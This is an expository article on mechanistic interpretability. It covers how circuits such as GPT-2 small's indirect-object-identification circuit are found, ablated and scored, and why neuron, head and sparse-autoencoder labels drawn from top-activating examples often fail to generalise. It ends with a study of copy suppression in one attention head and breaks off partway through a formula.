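# Do circuit findings in neural networks hold across inputs? Checking them on many samples and with interactive tools

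## What a circuit is and what it means for one to hold across inputs

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use the numbers inside a network to work out how it produces its outputs. A language model learns its procedure for completing a given kind of sentence during training, so researchers have to recover that procedure afterwards. They often describe it as a circuit, specifying which components are involved and how they are connected. They usually find and check the circuit on a narrow set of inputs, perhaps a few hundred sentences generated from a handful of templates, but the network accepts any text. It is hard to tell whether the explanation holds on the rest of that text, partly because "holds" can mean several things.

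### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The list starts out encoding the token itself. Each layer then adds something to it, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write:

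$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP (a small feed-forward network) adds. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns a weight to each token so far, combines information from their streams using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current token's stream. An MLP works on one token's stream at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

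Since layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph in which every head and MLP is a node, with an edge from each component to the later ones that can read its output. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) define a circuit as a subgraph made up of the input and output nodes and a subset of the edges that connects them. The nodes are usually heads and MLPs, but researchers sometimes use whole layers or single neurons instead. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and much of its appeal is that a team can examine all 144 heads one by one.

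### From a task to a circuit

Finding a circuit starts with a task, which in practice is a set of prompts and a way to score the answers. The best-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling the slots from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Either name can come first. They also made a corrupted version of the prompts with three unrelated names, so that the sentences stay grammatical but no longer have a right answer.

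The next step is to score each component, and the standard tool is patching. Researchers run the model on the clean prompt, but replace one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt, and measure how much worse the answer gets. Patching a component that matters for the task will worsen the answer. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which isolates the direct effect of one head on another. They hold all the other heads at their clean values, swap in the corrupted output of the head under study, record what the receiving component would then have computed, and run the model again with only that change. Working backwards from the output, they found the heads that directly produce the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on.

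Later methods automate the search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common procedure. These methods score every edge on every example, average each edge's scores over the examples, and rank the edges. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges whose circuit reaches a target score, generally at least 80% of the model's behaviour, on prompts held out from the search. The methods differ mainly in how they score an edge on one example. Some ablate each edge in turn, while others estimate the effect from gradients, which takes less compute.

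The averaging step implicitly assumes that the model treats all the examples the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when that is false. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on two tasks: adding numbers and recalling which object a prompt had placed in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, where 1 means a match with the full model. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. Then they ran one search on an equal mixture of the tasks and got a single circuit that scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks. Nearly all its edges were in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit can therefore score well on held-out prompts while combining two mechanisms, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this.

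### Ablating everything else

A subgraph by itself cannot run. Its components expect inputs from the rest of the network, and the researcher has to decide what to supply in place of the missing ones. This is ablation, and there are three common choices. Zero ablation replaces an output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over some set of prompts. Resample ablation uses its value on one other prompt, typically the corrupted twin. (Adding random noise to the input is a fourth, less common option.)

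Zero ablation can disrupt later components, which may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found it noisy in practice. Mean ablation removes the information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps what they share. Their reference prompts are the three-name sentences, so a head outside the circuit can still convey "a name goes here" but not which name.

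The choice of ablation therefore changes what the test measures. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a toy transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one that contains the same positions, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Each circuit is correct for its own ablation. The paper also compares the procedures of seven earlier studies and finds that no two matched in every respect. When the researchers varied the procedure for the IOI circuit, cutting edges gave substantially higher scores than cutting whole nodes, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.

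### Measuring the match

For IOI the usual score is the logit difference: the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on IOI at roughly 80%, presumably because some third word sometimes beats both names. A researcher who cares about those other words can use KL divergence instead, which compares the whole output distribution $P$ of the model with the distribution $Q$ of the circuit:

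$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, run with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model. There are several formulas for it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest, which divides the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. On the paper's IOI prompts, this gives 3.119 / 3.484 = 0.895. In the table below, $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ are the average logit differences of the model and the circuit, $F(\varnothing)$ is that of an empty circuit, in which every component takes its value from the corrupted prompt, and $s$ is the score on a single prompt.

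| Study | Faithfulness | Value for a perfect circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ | 0 |
| Nainani and colleagues | $F(C) / F(M)$ | 1 |
| Rai and colleagues | $(F(C) - F(\varnothing)) / (F(M) - F(\varnothing))$ | 1 |
| Shi and colleagues | average of $\lvert s(M) - s(C) \rvert^k$ over prompts, $k$ = 1 or 2 | 0 |

These differences can change a circuit's score. When the corrupted prompt has its own right answer, an empty circuit fed entirely from that prompt will tend to favour that answer, so $F(\varnothing)$ is likely to be negative. If it were −3, the same circuit that scored 0.895 as a plain ratio would score 6.119 / 6.484, or 0.94.

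The order of averaging matters more for whether a circuit holds across inputs. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the circuit is perfect by the first two formulas in the table. The ratio computed prompt by prompt is 75% on the first and 200% on the second, an average of 137.5%. The last formula, with $k$ = 1, gives an average error of 1. It is the only one that counts both errors, because it does not let an overshoot cancel an undershoot. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues recomputed the IOI score prompt by prompt, they got substantially higher percentages, which varied widely between prompts.

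All of these compare a circuit's behaviour with the model's. To compare two circuits with each other, researchers often count shared connections. Edge overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of edges that both circuits contain divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 edges have 140 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 60 / 140, or 0.43. This sounds worse than "60% shared", though both describe the same pair. Overlap also doesn't measure what the edges do. Two circuits can share most of their edges and still behave differently on a given prompt.

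### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small solves IOI with a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They assigned these steps to 26 attention heads of seven types. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the process starts at the second "John", where the name repeats.

At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and record its position. Induction heads obtain the same information less directly. In other settings, these heads continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier, they predict B when A appears again. Here, they attend from the second "John" to "and", the word after the first "John". They can find "and" because previous token heads have already marked it with the token before it. Both kinds of head thus indicate that "John"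 is a repeat and where it appeared earlier.

The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information at the last word, "to". Four of them read from the second "John" and change what the next group of heads looks for, so those heads pay less attention to "John". By patching in sentences with different names or name orders, Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

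The last group is the three name mover heads, which also act at "to". They attend to a name and raise its logit, and because "John" is suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

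The circuit also includes negative name movers, which attend to names as name movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident and so avoids large losses when they are wrong. The team found backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which normally do little of this work, had taken over.

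The full circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 87%. Its discoverers reported that it is still incomplete. They left the MLPs in place throughout, although the model cannot do the task if all MLPs after the first are removed. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether the two would degrade similarly. They did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps as large as 3.09.

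### Four meanings of "does it generalise?"

A claim like this one has two parts, a list of components and a story about what they compute, and either can fail without the other. It can also face four quite different demands. (Whether a circuit found in one model exists in another is a further problem, which Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes up; the four demands all concern a single model.)

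The weakest requirement for a circuit to hold across inputs is that it works on new prompts from the same templates, such as prompts with different names or with a school instead of a store. Testing this does little more than guard against a circuit that fits chance features of the original sample.

A circuit can also be tested on other wordings of the task. If "Mary was happy" is added between the two clauses, a human reader still expects John to give the drink to Mary. The three-step algorithm gives no answer, because both names now occur twice and it discards both. Nainani and colleagues report that GPT-2 small still usually gets such prompts right, so either the circuit's components or the explanation of what they do needs to be re-examined.

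A circuit finding can also be checked on the kind of text the model learned from, which for GPT-2 is a large collection of web pages. Hardly any of that text is about two people and a gift. Here researchers usually test a claim about a component, such as whether a "name mover" moves names wherever it is active or only appears to on sentences full of names. Induction heads are a reason for caution, because their label depended on the inputs under study. Researchers already knew them as heads that continue repeated sequences, and in the IOI circuit they turned out to supply a pointer to an earlier position. Wang and colleagues also tested some heads outside their templates, and confirmed on repeated strings of random tokens that the duplicate token and induction heads attend where they should. However, random tokens differ from both the templates and web text, and an attention pattern is only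 part of a head's function.

The strictest test of a circuit claim is whether it holds on inputs chosen to break it. This test looks at the worst case instead of the average. Wang and colleagues used their algorithm to design such prompts, with both names duplicated, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from under 1% to 23%. But they ran only the full model on these prompts, so they did not show what the circuit itself would do.

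The four do not form a hierarchy in which each includes the ones below it. A head might behave consistently on average over millions of web pages while its circuit fails on one awkward phrasing that is too rare to affect the average. A circuit might also hold under every rewording of its task, but that would not show what its heads do on a page of sports results.

A paper that reports a verified circuit has normally met only the first demand. The 87% for IOI comes from the same prompt generator that Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit, and the held-out set in the automated recipe is another sample from the same dataset. Nainani and colleagues observe that researchers typically analyse a circuit only in the prompt format they used to find it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) makes the broader criticism that most work in the field tailors its interpretations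 to a fixed task and model.

Researchers study circuits on templated prompts partly out of habit and partly because their methods rely on structure that templates provide. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output separately for every template, so that subjects were averaged only with subjects and verbs only with verbs, and they used only one-token names and objects to keep the positions aligned. Resample ablation requires a matching corrupted version of every prompt, and the logit difference requires a designated wrong answer. Templates supply the aligned positions, the corrupted prompts and the wrong answers, but an arbitrary paragraph from the web supplies none of them, so the requirements that make these measurements clean also confine them to templates.

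Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) state in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a measurement shows an effect on the evaluated prompts for the chosen ablation, but does not yet show that only this circuit produces the behaviour. Within those limits, the IOI result is that GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its average preference for the right name on sentences from 15 templates when the MLPs are untouched and every head outside the circuit is set to its average over three-name sentences.

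## Looking at examples, and how it misleads

Wang and colleagues found the heads of the IOI circuit by patching, but a name like "name mover" usually comes from somebody looking at a few sentences and noticing where a head attends. Neuron labels start in much the same way. The method is quick, and it is hard to form a first guess any other way. But the examples are usually extreme and usually come from one dataset, and a person who wants to find a pattern in ten sentences often can.

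### How a component gets its label

A neuron produces one number per token, its activation. To label a neuron, a researcher runs the network over a body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token and reads the passages where it is highest. If the ten highest activations are all on words like "Monday" and "Friday", the researcher labels the neuron a "days of the week" neuron. Researchers do the same for image networks, using photographs instead of text. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes a common practice of studying the nine images that activate a unit most.

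An attention head has no single number to sort by, so researchers look at its attention weights instead. On an IOI sentence they check where the head attends from the final "to". If the answer is "Mary", and the equivalent name in the next sentence and the one after, the head looks like a name mover. A program can do the looking. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, screens every head in a model with a ratio:

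$$\text{name-mover score} = \frac{\text{attention from the last word to the indirect object}}{\text{attention from the last word to the subject}}$$

The subject, "John", appears twice, and the denominator uses whichever appearance gets more attention. A score of 20 means that the head gives "Mary" twenty times the weight it gives that "John".

Language models now also do much of the reading. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. GPT-4 received passages marked with a neuron's activations and summarised what the neuron seemed to respond to. It then used only the summary to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages. The summary's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

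### What ten examples can rule out

Suppose that a label is wrong for a fraction $p$ of the inputs it is meant to cover. If a researcher draws $n$ of those inputs at random, the chance that none of them reveals a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten examples this limit is 26%, so a label can look perfect on ten random inputs and still fail on a quarter of the rest. A hundred examples without a failure lower the limit to 3%, and a thousand lower it to 0.3%. For large samples the limit is close to $3/n$. If a label fails 1% of the time, ten random examples have just under a 10% chance of including a failure.

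All of this assumes a random sample, and top-activating examples are not random. Suppose a neuron responds to 10,000 tokens in some corpus. Its top ten are a thousandth of those, picked because they are extreme, and they put no limit on what the other 9,990 are. Reading the top hundred still gives no bound. The top examples can also hide a second meaning. If a unit responds to dog faces with a strength of 10 and to car wheels with a strength of 7, and the dataset has plenty of dogs, its top nine images will all be dogs. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* warns that the top nine may reflect only one of several kinds of thing that a unit prefers.

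Mixing in some random examples helps less than one might expect. Half of the ten passages in the GPT-4 score were random and half were top-activating. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out why a bad explanation can still pass. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The five top-activating passages will all contain "2000", which fits. The mistake can only come to light if one of the five random passages happens to contain "2001". If a fraction $q$ of the corpus does, the chance is

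$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

For a word that turns up in one passage in 10,000, that is 0.05%. The explanation would get a perfect score almost every time.

### An audit of 300 confident explanations

Huang and colleagues then tested the explanations of 300 neurons, sampled from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, the best 0.6% of the collection. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. The first set tested whether the neuron responds to everything the explanation covers. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The second set tested whether the neuron responds to anything else. The researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

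Precision averaged 0.64, meaning that the neuron was inactive on about a third of the phrases that fit its explanation. Recall averaged 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the neurons' activations in the test. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on the combined measure, so the GPT-4 explanations do carry information. The GPT-4 score didn't help tell good explanations from bad ones, since its correlation with the combined measure was −0.1. This is partly because all 300 had high scores to begin with, which leaves little variation to correlate with.

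The individual errors are more informative than the averages. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not to "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also responded consistently to "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The days it did not respond to tended to lack an "on" before them. So the neuron may have responded more to what follows "on" than to days, which would be the most common words in that position. Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on big and major ones. In most of the errors the researchers examined, though, the neuron responded to text that had no clear link to the explanation but formed a coherent group of its own. We would expect this if single neurons often represent several unrelated concepts.

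The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as a response, however weak. Counting only strong responses would probably give better figures. But a label that holds only for strong responses is a narrower claim than these explanations, and a reader who sees "days of the week" would not guess that the restriction applied.

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that response, so Huang and colleagues added a causal test. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". The researchers ran the first prompt but replaced the values of chosen neurons with their values from the second prompt. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. They wrote two tasks like this for each of six kinds of concept, including numbers, verbs, places and people's names. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had linked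 them to the concept, then swapped the values of larger and larger groups, starting from the top.

On most tasks, choosing which neurons to swap by their explanations did no better than choosing them at random, with numbers the one exception. The neurons as a whole did contain the information, since choosing them by how well their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect. But that 20% was still hundreds of neurons, and swapping a single neuron did not change the answer on any task.

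### One dataset at a time

Reading further down the list would fix the problem with extremes, but it would not help if the whole list came from the wrong kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of this second problem. BERT is a Google language model that turns text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which other programs can use. Each position in an embedding is a neuron, and its value for a sentence is its activation.

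The researchers used four datasets: questions from the website Quora, a set of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, Wikipedia, and a collection of books. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation in each dataset. Annotators read these sets blind, along with control sets of ten random sentences, and noted any pattern they saw. They found a pattern for 80% of neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. With only one dataset, this result could have seemed enough to label most of the neurons.

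The labels changed with the dataset. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, where a neuron with a single meaning should have shown only one pattern. A researcher with only the Quora questions and another with only the books could each have given the same neuron a clear, well-supported name, and the two names would often have been unrelated.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the shape of BERT's embedding space. Each sentence is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a neuron's top-activating sentences are the points furthest along its axis. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space because it covers a narrow slice of English, such as Quora questions or sentences from novels. Within a region, the points furthest in a given direction are often close together, and BERT places sentences with similar content near each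 other. The top ten sentences therefore tend to resemble one another, whether or not the axis has any meaning. In another dataset, the furthest points in the same direction lie in a different part of the space, so the top ten sentences have something different in common.

The argument also applies to combinations of neurons, which correspond to slanted directions in the space, and the same illusion appeared there. This matters because many researchers have since moved from studying single neurons to studying such directions. The BERT results leave open whether the illusion is as strong in models like GPT-2. But the argument requires only narrow datasets and a space in which similar texts lie close together, and neither is unusual.

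Circuit research faces a more severe form of the same problem, because fifteen sentence templates about two people and a gift cover much less of English than Quora does. Finding a head that attends to the right name in all of them establishes a pattern only in that dataset.

### Finding a pattern in anything

Annotators reported a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences, although there was none to find. At that rate, a researcher who read 1,000 such sets would come away with about 140 labels. The annotators also differed in what they saw. Ten sentences can share a topic, tone, length, grammar or a repeated word, and nobody decides in advance which of these will count as a pattern.

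A stricter control is to randomise the network instead of the sentences. Sparse autoencoders have made this possible on a large scale. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label features as they do neurons, mostly by having a language model describe the examples that activate them most. An automatic score then measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

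In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies whose weights had been replaced by random numbers and which produce gibberish. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. The Llama model then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones on which the feature was active. For the largest model, Pythia-6.9b, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. In small models such as Pythia-70m, the random versions scored lower.

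The features of a random network seem to be readable because the same word always gets the same vector, which is true even before a network has learned anything. In another control, every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector, and the interpretability scores dropped to about chance. Heap and colleagues also counted how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few, while those of trained networks covered a wider range in the later layers. A label such as "responds to the word river" can therefore be accurate in a random network, but it describes only the input text, because the network has no learned computation. The token count separated random from trained networks where the interpretability score did not, though the researchers call it only an indirect measure of how abstract a feature is.

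Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version they set the dictionary's directions at random and let training move them only slightly. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, descriptions of these features predicted activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a normally trained autoencoder. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other half of the autoencoder, which decides when each feature is active, had trained freely. When the researchers instead froze that half at random, making the contexts that trigger each feature arbitrary, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. Most features with random triggers were therefore unreadable, but a researcher who picks the clearest examples for a paper will pick from the minority that looked fine.

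### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Someone who has understood a unit from its examples should be able to predict how it will respond to a new input. Several groups have tested this with image networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), by Borowski and colleagues, gave participants reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Some participants saw real photographs that activated the unit. Others saw feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as much as possible. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic images and 92% with the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline.

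This is good evidence that people learn something from top-activating examples. But the task is fairly easy, because one of the two photographs activates the unit strongly and the other does not. It tests whether people who have seen some extreme examples can recognise another. They rarely have to judge photographs that activate the unit moderately, where a label is most likely to be wrong.

The results were much weaker when people were asked about causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, covered part of a photograph with a square, in one of two places, and asked which square would change a unit's activation more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads should choose the square over the head. People with no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering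 the main object is a sensible guess for any unit. Feature visualisations raised this to 67%, and photographs from the dataset gave about the same. The two tasks differ in too many ways to compare their scores directly, but people who can tell which image activates a unit strongly evidently may not know what in the image activates it.

There is also a theoretical reason not to generalise from such successes. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that for every unit whose behaviour people correctly predict from feature visualisations, there is another possible unit, from the same mathematical family, for which the same predictions would be wrong. The 82% still holds for the units in the experiment, but it has to be measured again for the next network.

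### Heads that attend to the right word and don't matter

An attention pattern shows what a head is reading, which seems more solid than a list of sentences, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on what the head reads. Xu tested this for IOI in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. All three assign a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts.

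In each model, Xu used attention alone to pick the five heads that looked most like name movers and the five that looked most like S-inhibition heads. He then mean-ablated each group and measured how often the right name was still the model's top choice. For comparison, he removed five random heads from the same layers, ten times. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Name movers removed | Random heads removed | S-inhibition heads removed | Random heads removed |
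|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

OLMoE was the only model in which the heads that looked like name movers clearly mattered more than random ones. Pythia's best candidate had a name-mover score of almost 20, compared with 4 in OLMo and 8 in OLMoE. Anyone choosing heads by their attention patterns would therefore have been most confident about Pythia, but removing its top five candidates made the model slightly better. Pythia depended most on previous token heads in the earlier layers, and removing them lowered its accuracy by 82 points. Xu thinks the answer is already in the residual stream by the time the later heads attend to the name.

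That reading may go too far. In GPT-2 small, backup heads made up for missing name movers, and nobody concluded that the name movers did nothing. Something similar may happen in Pythia. When Xu removed the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model began to score the wrong name higher than the right one on average. So the name movers seem to contribute something that shows up only when other heads are missing.

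Whether heads appear to matter also depends on the score. Removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE did not change accuracy, but it reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Judged by accuracy alone, these heads would look like another set with the right pattern and no role.

In a second task, choosing heads by their attention patterns picked out ones that lowered the model's accuracy. The prompts gave two people's cities and then asked about one of them, such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in". Xu removed the five heads in Pythia that attended most to the correct city, and accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, a common pattern in attention heads that has little to do with content. They also attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one, so labeling them as heads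 that attend to the correct city would have been a poor description even of their attention.

These numbers call for caution because they come from a single-author preprint that tested one trained copy of each model. The preprint also reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on theirs, and a gap that large needs an explanation. The random controls also show how unreliable small samples can be. Xu first used a single random draw for each comparison. For the S-inhibition heads in OLMo, that draw improved accuracy by 5 points, which made the real heads look infinitely more important than the random ones. Over ten draws, the random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio fell to about five. The exact figures don't change the general finding that attention patterns alone did not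 predict which heads the models relied on.

### Sampling the whole range, and curve detectors

To avoid relying on extreme examples, a researcher can divide a unit's activations into bands from weakest to strongest, draw random examples from each, and add some where the unit was inactive. The arithmetic for random samples then applies within each band. Korznikov and colleagues did part of this in their scoring. Their descriptions came from up to 15 top-activating passages, but they tested them on 50 passages where the feature was active at varying strengths and 50 random ones where it was inactive.

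The random half of such a test is still weak, for the reason Huang and colleagues gave. Inputs that fit a description but leave the feature inactive show that the description is too broad, but 50 random passages will seldom include one. Someone has to seek them out, as Huang and colleagues did by writing sentences to fit each explanation. The samples should also come from more than one dataset, given the BERT results, and the test needs a baseline, given the results on random networks.

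The most thorough example of this approach is a 2020 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues of a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neurons seemed to respond to curved lines, and each appeared to prefer curves at a different angle. The researchers began with the usual synthetic images and top-activating photographs, then sorted photographs from the full range of activations by hand according to whether they contained a suitable curve. Photographs that strongly activated a neuron nearly always contained one, while those that activated it weakly included some with imperfect curves and some with no visible curve.

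They also drew artificial curves and varied the angle and radius in small steps to see how each neuron's response changed. They rotated photographs that activated one neuron and watched its response fade as the neuron for the next angle responded more strongly. They read the weights that feed into the neurons and saw how simpler detectors for lines and edges combine along the path of a curve. In later work they wrote such weights by hand, and the resulting artificial neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

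These tests are convincing together because they would go wrong in different ways, so a false label is unlikely to pass all of them. Natural photographs show curves as parts of wheels, cups and faces, so a neuron that detects round objects could pass for a curve detector. Drawn curves remove the objects, but they look like nothing the network saw in training. Synthetic images show only what activates the neuron most strongly. The weights don't depend on any choice of images, but a person reading them can still see what they hope to see.

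Curves, however, are unusually easy to study because a researcher can vary their angle and radius while holding the rest of the image fixed. A textual feature such as "the name that appeared only once" has no comparable quantity to vary. The work also took a great deal of effort for a handful of neurons. For a component of a language model, the closest equivalent to the full range of activations is its behaviour on every token of a large corpus, which researchers have measured for at least one attention head in GPT-2 small.

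## Measuring one attention head over a whole text corpus

The head is 10.7 in GPT-2 small, meaning head 7 in layer 10, with both counted from zero. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which lower the score of a name. Wang and colleagues tested both heads only on names, using the same copying test as for the name movers. The name was among the five lowest-scoring tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

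*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) tries to explain what head 10.7 does on all text. It cites the BERT illusion as a reason to distrust explanations drawn from narrow datasets. The paper studies the head on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and claims that the head has one main role across the whole corpus, which it calls copy suppression. In copy suppression, the head lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict that token and it has already appeared in the text.

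### Copy suppression in three steps

Suppose GPT-2 small has to predict the word after "All's fair in love and". The earlier layers tend to repeat words from the text, and by layer 10 they favour "love". At the word "and", head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". Without the head, the model completes the phrase as "love and love".

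The researchers used the logit lens to see which tokens the model favours partway through. The lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores, using the matrix that the model normally applies after the last layer. The scores are rough because the later layers have not yet added their contributions.

According to the explanation, the head attends to an earlier copy of the token that the model is about to predict, and its output lowers that token's score. Both claims can be checked on any text because neither depends on names, gifts or any other detail of a particular task.

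### Sampling the text where the head matters

McDougall and colleagues first looked for the places where the head helps most. They mean-ablated it and recorded how much the model's loss rose at each token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The 5% of tokens with the largest increases accounted for half of the head's total benefit. The researchers sampled from this 5% and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

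1. One of the ten tokens that the model favoured just before the head acted had already appeared in the text.
2. That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
3. That token was one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of cases met all three. For example, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head lowers the score of a third "Adobe" at the point where the next word is "passwords". Readers can look through more examples in a web application that the team released with the paper.

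Using fixed conditions is better than reading ten sentences and naming whatever they seem to share. But the sample still includes only extreme cases in which the head helped. The 80% figure doesn't cover the other 95% of tokens, which account for the other half of the head's benefit, or the cases where the head makes the prediction worse.

### Reading the weights

The next set of tests used no text. An attention head's query-key weights determine where it attends, and its output-value weights determine what it writes once it attends there. Both are fixed after training, so a researcher can multiply them out for every token in the vocabulary.

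For the output side, McDougall and colleagues computed

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

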